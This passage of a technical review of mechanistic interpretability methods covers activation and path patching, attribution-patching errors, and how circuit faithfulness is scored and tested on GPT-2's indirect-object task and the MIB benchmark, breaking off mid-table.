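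They ran a similar comparison on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified several classes of attention head. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use that signal to reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the name movers copy the name they attend to into the output. Negative name movers counteract this by lowering that name's logit.

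Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and patched one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the score, they detected these heads:

| Class of head | Heads in class | Detected with swapping | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 1 | 0 |
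| Duplicate-token | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither method came close to finding the whole set. With noise, one duplicate-token head also appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues found evidence that it helps.

The attention patterns suggest why noise gives misleading results here. In clean runs, the name movers put an average weight of 0.58 on the right name. Swapping kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles, whereas noise split the heads' attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after swapping (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). So noise removed the information about who was giving the drink and also disturbed the mechanism that uses it.

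That evidence comes from the name task, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the factual-recall peak is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise can destroy all the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, whereas swapping it for the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a landmark. A component that only detects landmarks could therefore matter under noise but not under swapping.

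Noise also needs the right strength. Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the token vectors hardly affected the predictions, which left little for a patch to restore. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in another subject instead of adding noise, wherever a comparable subject with the same number of tokens exists. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) followed that advice on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The residual stream again had a strong effect at the last subject token. In GPT models, the MLP layers had an effect only at this early site, but none of the other kinds of internal state in Mamba showed that pattern.

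### How the score changes the answer

Zhang and Nanda repeated their tests with three scores: the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and the KL divergence between the clean run's output and the other runs' outputs.

Probability can miss components that harm performance, because it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A harmful head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as detected. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and was detected only with the logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and both negative name movers were detected only with the logit difference.

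Probability also exaggerates large effects relative to small ones. If the logit difference starts at −3.5 and only the two names compete, adding 1.4 raises the probability of "Mary" by about 8 percentage points, and adding 2.8 raises it by about 30. Twice the effect on the logits gives nearly four times the effect on probability. This may be part of the reason the last subject token stood out so strongly in causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at that token and divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

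| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the score, the middle subject tokens together mattered more than the last subject token. The claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

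The logit difference can make damage look like recovery. In the corrupted run, the wrong name's logit is 3.5 higher than the correct name's, so a patch that only erased this gap would move the difference from −3.5 to 0 and score a recovery of 0.5. When the prompt is corrupted with noise, there is also no natural wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the swapped prompt.

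KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so it does not require specifying a wrong answer. In the name task, it detected both negative name movers under either corruption. But it also counts changes unrelated to the choice between Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for locating components and consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits.

### Noising and denoising

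The patches so far put clean activations into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose the behaviour depends on two components, A and B. Write 1 for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value, and let $f(A, B)$ be the output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Both gates output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching A alone gives these effects:

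| Gate | Noising A: $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$ | Denoising A: $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $1 - 0 = 1$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ |
| OR | $1 - 1 = 0$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ |

The same holds for B, so noising either input alone changes the output of the AND gate but not the OR gate, and denoising either input alone restores the output of the OR gate but not the AND gate. The difference between A's noising and denoising effects shows how much A's effect depends on the state of B.

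An effect from noising is evidence that A is necessary while everything else is clean, and an effect from denoising is evidence that A is sufficient when the rest of the network starts from the corrupted prompt. An effect of 0 in either direction doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Mueller (2024) stresses in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interventions like noising systematically miss causes that are each sufficient, as in the OR gate. Even running both directions can miss causes. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three components are clean and 0 otherwise. Noising any one component leaves two clean, and denoising any one leaves only one clean, so patching a single component always has an effect of 0 even though all three matter.

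Denoising can also miss a component that the behaviour depends on, which affects how to read causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, but denoising the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

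The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the head's computation. Similarly, the vector that Meng and colleagues restored at layer 15 contained whatever the first 15 or so layers had computed at that token. Its large effect shows that the later layers could use the information in it, but not which layers produced that information. The test with frozen MLP outputs therefore adds information that the basic trace could not provide.

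### What a pair of prompts can reveal

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and with an Italian translation to find where it represents the language. Patching a component that responds to both landmarks in the same way will have no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on that component.

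Researchers can corrupt the name task's sentence in several ways, and each lets them trace something different. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the clean sentence "Mary and John … John", whose answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted names | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now the second name, "John" | Components that carry the answer's identity or its position |
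| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is "John" but still comes first | Components that carry its identity, not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name repeats | Components that depend on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names change, and none repeats | Almost every component specific to the task |

Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John". They found all three with almost every combination of method and score when they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". Someone who ran only the first experiment could have concluded that two of the heads that write the answer play no part in the task.

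Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes when searching for components, since these make it clearer what each component tracks. They recommend testing a finished account on a wide range of prompts that vary everything it mentions, to confirm it.

Good pairs are also hard to make for new tasks. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say this is the practical obstacle that has kept circuit discovery mostly to a few standard tasks. Their software uses templates to build pairs from a user's own data. Of its six best-tested discovery methods, four need pairs and two need only clean inputs.

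### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads from the residual stream. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and so does patching a later head B that reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B merely strengthens or weakens A's signal. Patching whole components can't distinguish these cases, but path patching can, because it limits the change to chosen connections.

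Wang and colleagues introduced the technique for a sending head and one or more receivers. They first ran the original sentence with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head kept at its original value, and recorded what the receivers would have computed. Then they ran the original sentence again with only the receivers set to the recorded values, and measured the logit difference. The result measures the sender's influence on the receivers, excluding any influence that passes through other heads. The influence may still pass through MLP layers, because they let those recompute.

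Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths from input to output. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Writing out its computation in full, with a separate copy of the input for each path, gives

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

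When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. To test whether the path through both layers matters, a researcher changes only $x_3$. The number of paths doubles with each added layer. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so it has $2^{24}$ paths, or nearly 17 million, even if we count each layer as one unit and ignore attention between words. In practice, researchers have to test groups of paths.

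Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check a popular explanation of induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text completes a later "N" with "athan". In the simple version of this explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses that mark to find what followed "N" last time and copies it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, and replaced the input to all the paths through the induction heads that are unimportant under this explanation. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means matching the original loss on every token, the simple explanation scored 28.2%.

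The researchers then added paths in which first-layer heads read the current token and pass it on to the induction heads, which raised the score to 48.6%. The simple account had identified the right heads but left out much of the information passed between them, and patching whole heads would not have shown this. The researchers chose the extra paths after seeing the first result, so the investigation was adaptive even though each test was static.

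Mueller warns that separate tests of each link in a causal chain don't establish the whole chain, because component A can affect component B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. For example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the boulder does not cause the hiker's survival. To support a claim about the whole chain, the researcher has to change A and measure the output, with the patch confined to the path through B.

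### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching takes one run for every component and every pair of prompts. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. In the noising direction, the estimate for a component with activation $a$ is

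$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a m,$$

where $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each number in the clean activation changes. The method needs two forward passes to collect the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradient for every component. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes how later work applied the same idea to the connections between components.

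The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one. Attention often violates this assumption. When a head chooses between two tokens, its weight on one of them follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the input to this curve is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$, which is too small by a factor of more than 40.

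Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the parts of attention heads that determine where they attend. They largely fixed the problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows, which takes less extra compute than two forward passes. Errors can also arise when a component's direct and indirect effects on the score nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01. To address this, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes an additional backward pass for each layer.

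Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the remaining error to the way the rest of the network responds. They compared the curvature (how fast the slope changes) of the patched neuron's own activation function with that of the whole network after it. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). This doesn't contradict Kramár and colleagues' success with attention weights, because Zhang and Wang studied head outputs and MLP neuron activations and did not test that fix.

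Their own correction adds a term for the network's curvature,

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. It costs one more backward pass per component. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

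| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the name task, except in one case where a single step overshoots. It barely helps with factual recall, where the estimates are worst. Errors this large can change which heads a study reports. In GPT-2, one duplicate-token head ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

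Another remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. For a single component, the average becomes exact as the number of points grows, but Zhang and Wang found that ten points left an error of 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. They also estimate that using ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. By default, Seth and colleagues use a variant that takes less compute and scores all the connections together.

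These estimates can be checked with exact patching. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank the components, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This identifies components whose effects were overestimated, but not those ranked too low. To look for the latter, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper confidence bound on the size of any effect they missed.

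Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. The method measures those few components exactly and uses their errors to adjust the other estimates. It uses earlier measurements to choose which components to patch, so the plan is no longer static.

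## Testing a set of components as a circuit

Patching one component at a time ranks components by their individual effects, but the network's choice of "Mary" over "John" depends on many components working together. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

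### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the name task in GPT-2 small. They propose that the network finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one. They attribute these steps to 26 of the 144 attention heads, divided into seven groups. The table gives each head's layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0.

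| Group | Heads | Where they work | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Mark that word as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Give the same signal, using the previous-token heads' mark |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
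| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last word | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The last word | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 spread their attention more widely than the other heads in their groups, and Zhang and Nanda leave them out of their counts. Each head belongs to the circuit only at the word where it performs its function. If we count each head separately at each word, the circuit includes 1.1% of these head-word pairs.

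The circuit does not explain the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running in their main experiments. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the network unable to do the task.

Wang and colleagues computed the averages for their mean ablation from reference prompts with three different names, such as "When Lucy and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar of the original sentences but remove the information that a name repeats. An average over the original sentences would have preserved that information, because a name repeats in all of them. The researchers averaged separately for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

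### The discovery of the backup heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, so they found the three name movers first. To check that they hadn't missed any similar heads, they ablated all three at once, and the average logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated their path patching on the damaged network and found that other heads were writing the right name. They kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group, a choice they call arbitrary. In the undamaged network, only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers also changed. Head 10.7 worked against the right name before the ablation and supported it afterward.

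The backup heads would have seemed to matter little in a static sweep that ablates one head at a time in the intact network. Wang and colleagues found them because they used the result of one ablation to design the next experiment.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole network and $F(C)$ the average logit difference after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$. Wang and colleagues first measured faithfulness, the gap between the network and the circuit:

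$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

The network scores 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit alone scores about 3.10, or 87% of the original.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of a mechanism. Suppose that a network contains two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the network to respond alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

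$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the researcher also ablates $K$. In the example, ablating the sub-circuit that the researcher found leaves the circuit with nothing, while the network carries on using the other one.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, which they could have fixed in advance. The circuit passed these tests, as all the gaps were small. It failed an adaptive test, in which they built subsets greedily, adding one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This search found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the network's whole logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation.

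The third criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude components that do nothing. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Without $K$, a backup head would look useless, because removing it changes little while the name movers still work. Every component in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low bar, and the researcher can choose the most favourable $K$ for each component.

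Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the three more diffuse heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, probably partly because it leaves out the heads that lower the correct name's logit. The simpler circuit was much less complete when tested with random subsets and whole-group ablations, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the circuit that leaves out half the heads.

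### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list six choices that go into such a score, including the replacement value, the word positions, and whether to ablate components or the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

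Miller and colleagues then rescored the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves the remaining heads connected in ways the circuit doesn't include. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. When Miller and colleagues did this only at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the network it is supposed to explain. This result is awkward because they consider this the test that best matches the original hypothesis.

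Ablating at every word position consistently lowered the score. Replacing whole heads' outputs with resampled activations gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The score rose with the number of reference prompts used for the average and was higher for sentences that mention the giver first ("John and Mary … John") than for those that mention the giver second.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One of them is used to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all of the network's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the rate for guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacements supplied a wrong answer. The same accuracy can therefore mean different things under the two methods.

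The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the network works. One such network reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection essential. Three automated search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this network, but Miller and colleagues found that they recovered the circuit perfectly when each method was judged using its own type of ablation.

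The choice of ablation depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name rather than another word, and mean ablation if that behavior is taken as given. A circuit described by its connections and word positions should also be tested at that level of detail.

### Why a good average can hide failures

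An average of 87% could mean that the circuit reproduces 87% of the logit difference on every sentence, or that it reproduces 174% on half of the sentences and 0% on the others. In the second case, the circuit doesn't behave like the network on any sentence. For the name circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

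The extreme scores come from dividing by small numbers. Suppose the network's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's logit differences on the same sentences are 5 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 98%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 83% and 1,000%, which average to 542%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit with the second.

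The first method gives a more stable number, but an excess on one sentence can cancel a shortfall on another. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also proposes reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which intervening on the circuit changes the score by at least a stated amount.

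### Putting published circuits through hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed three strict statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

The equivalence test compares the circuit and the network input by input. If they perform equally well, each should come out ahead about half the time. The circuit fails if the data rule out

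$$\left|P\big(s(C(X)) > s(M(X))\big) - \tfrac12\right| < 0.1,$$

where $s$ is the task score. The independence test looks at what is left after ablating the circuit. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the damaged network's score should be statistically independent of the intact network's score.

The minimality test compares each connection in the circuit with connections that presumably do nothing. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the added connections. A connection counts as necessary if removing it has a larger effect than removing a random one in at least 90% of cases. The circuit fails the test if even one of its connections is clearly unnecessary.

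| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation) | 4 layers, attention only | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Names | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

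It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main text describes it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the random ones.

The equivalence test is very strict. The name circuit beat the network on 24% of inputs, when passing required roughly 40–60%. A circuit that always scored 1% lower than the network would fail too, because the test doesn't measure the size of the difference. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' minimality check had not revealed this, because it tested heads instead of connections and allowed a different $K$ for each head.

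A pass means only that the data didn't rule out the hypothesis, so it doesn't prove that a circuit is good. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit, and misses would be more likely with few inputs.

They also ran two more lenient tests against random circuits. In the first, the name and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of it. In the second, ablating any of the four circuits did more harm than ablating an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit failed this second test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network.

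They also found that, on the name and Greater-Than tasks, ablating the whole network did less harm than ablating only the circuit when they used activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros. This is hard to fit with a simple idea of necessity. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect with attention heads. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 lowered it by about 4.7, which they attribute to interactions between heads. A large drop after ablating a circuit is therefore poor evidence that the circuit contains the whole mechanism.

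### MIB and its latest results

Most of the tests so far evaluate individual circuits, whereas *MIB* is a benchmark that compares the methods for finding them. It uses fixed prompts with fixed corrupted versions and covers four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A second track tests methods for locating a single variable inside a network, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

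The benchmark defines faithfulness relative to a network with every component ablated, written $\varnothing$:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}.$$

A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, so it can't gain an advantage by choosing a convenient one. If $C_k$ is its circuit with a share $k$ of the network's connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

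CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full network's, and 0 is best. Leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, can raise a circuit's CPR but makes the circuit a less accurate model of the network.

Attribution patching on connections with averaged (integrated) gradients was the best method overall in the original comparison. Exact patching of every connection measures each connection's effect without approximation, but it was not always better. Its CMD on the name task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. It was so slow that the MIB team ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

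*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods to be tested on hidden data. The table gives CMD for two of the entries and three baselines.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
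| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| With averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Keeping connections with a stable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The last method discards connections that help on some samples of the training data and harm on others. It had some of the best scores, but did badly on the colour questions in Llama-3.1. The average of four methods did best on CPR, scoring 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for averaged gradients. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' preference for the right answer was more than twice as strong as the full network's.

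*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested relevance patching on Llama-3.1. This method replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total attribution from one layer to the next. Compared with the methods in the original benchmark, it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

All the leading methods do far better than random, but a low CMD is weak evidence that a method's very small circuits work well. The score is averaged over a range of circuit sizes, and circuits with more than a tenth of the connections make up nine tenths of that range. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior until they contained 3% of the connections, and all of it from then on, its CMD would be 0.03.

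### Necessity, sufficiency, interchange and specificity

Barez and colleagues set out a protocol of four tests for a set of components $S$ and a behaviour $B$.

1. For necessity, the researcher ablates $S$ and measures the share of performance lost, $1 - F(M \setminus S)/F(M)$.
2. For sufficiency, the researcher ablates everything except $S$ and measures the share that survives, $F(S)/F(M)$.
3. For interchange, the researcher swaps the activations of $S$ between inputs that call for different behaviours and checks that the output follows the swap.
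4. For specificity, the researcher ablates $S$ and measures the effect on other behaviours as well. If $s(S, B)$ is the change in the score for $B$, specificity is $|s(S,B)| \,/\, \sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|$, where the sum includes $B$ itself.

Wang and colleagues' 87% is a sufficiency score in these terms. They also ran a version of the interchange test on the four S-inhibition heads, replacing the heads' outputs with those from sentences where the two names' roles were reversed. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network now gave the other name the higher logit, by almost as much. Reversing only the position of the first "John" changed the difference to −0.99, and reversing only the name's identity changed it to 1.77. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, but position has the larger effect.

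The necessity and sufficiency tests also need random sets of components as controls, because ablating any large set is likely to damage a network. Barez and colleagues ask for random sets of the same size as the circuit, but matching size alone may not be enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, so a random set of equal size would consist mostly of attention heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) draw their random sets from outside the circuit and match them to it in both size and component type.

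One study covered six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score for at least half of the prompts. Ablating it lowered accuracy more than ablating a matched random set of components on every task except Boolean logic, where the difference was small.

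The specificity results were much worse. With averaged gradients as the attribution method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Ablating a matched random set from outside the circuit could not have revealed this problem, because such a set excludes the components that every task needs. Other tasks' circuits are a better control for claims about specificity.

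Circuits made of individual neurons were specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons shared by at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 78–89% for heads and MLP layers. Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading of the overlap between larger components, that networks may reuse general-purpose machinery for many tasks. If so, the shared components are worth studying, but they do not explain any one task.

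Even a correct circuit may not score perfectly on necessity and sufficiency. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours have redundant pathways. For example, the name movers write the correct name in the intact network, yet ablating all three reduces the logit difference by only 5%.

### What a high faithfulness score supports

A high score supports the claim that, on these prompts and with this replacement, the network can reach about the same average score without input-specific information from the components outside the circuit. The claim is stronger if the circuit is small, the scores vary little between prompts, and random circuits of the same size do much worse. The components outside the circuit may still contribute through their average output, which mean ablation supplies.

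A circuit's faithfulness also doesn't show that it is the only faithful circuit. The 13-head and 26-head circuits are both faithful on the name task. Two discovery methods can also produce circuits with very different components. When Li and Subramani used averaged gradients and relevance patching on the same task, the resulting circuits shared only 23% of their combined components. When they used averaged gradients on two different tasks, the circuits shared 56%. Repeating an automated search on a new sample of data can also produce a different circuit.

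The roles researchers assign to the heads also don't affect faithfulness. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the descriptions of the induction heads and the name movers, the circuit would still have scored 87%. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks such as MIB, which measure how well a method locates a circuit but don't test the explanation of its parts.

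One way to test the explanation is to predict behaviour on new inputs. If the network identifies the giver by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The network ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not responsible. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account of the circuit does not cover.

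## Interaction effects between components

The drop in score after patching one attention head depends on both the head and the rest of the network, which keeps running during the patch. The same head can matter a lot when the other activations are clean and not at all when they are corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how to split the measured effect into a part that runs through the component alone and a part that depends on activations elsewhere in the network.

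Interaction effects arise because later layers read only the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. Patching changes one term of that sum and leaves the others unchanged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other terms the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream as it entered the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so their response to a change in one term can depend on all the others.

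### Four outputs, two effects

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ the component's activations on them. A researcher can run either prompt with either activation, which gives four outputs:

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
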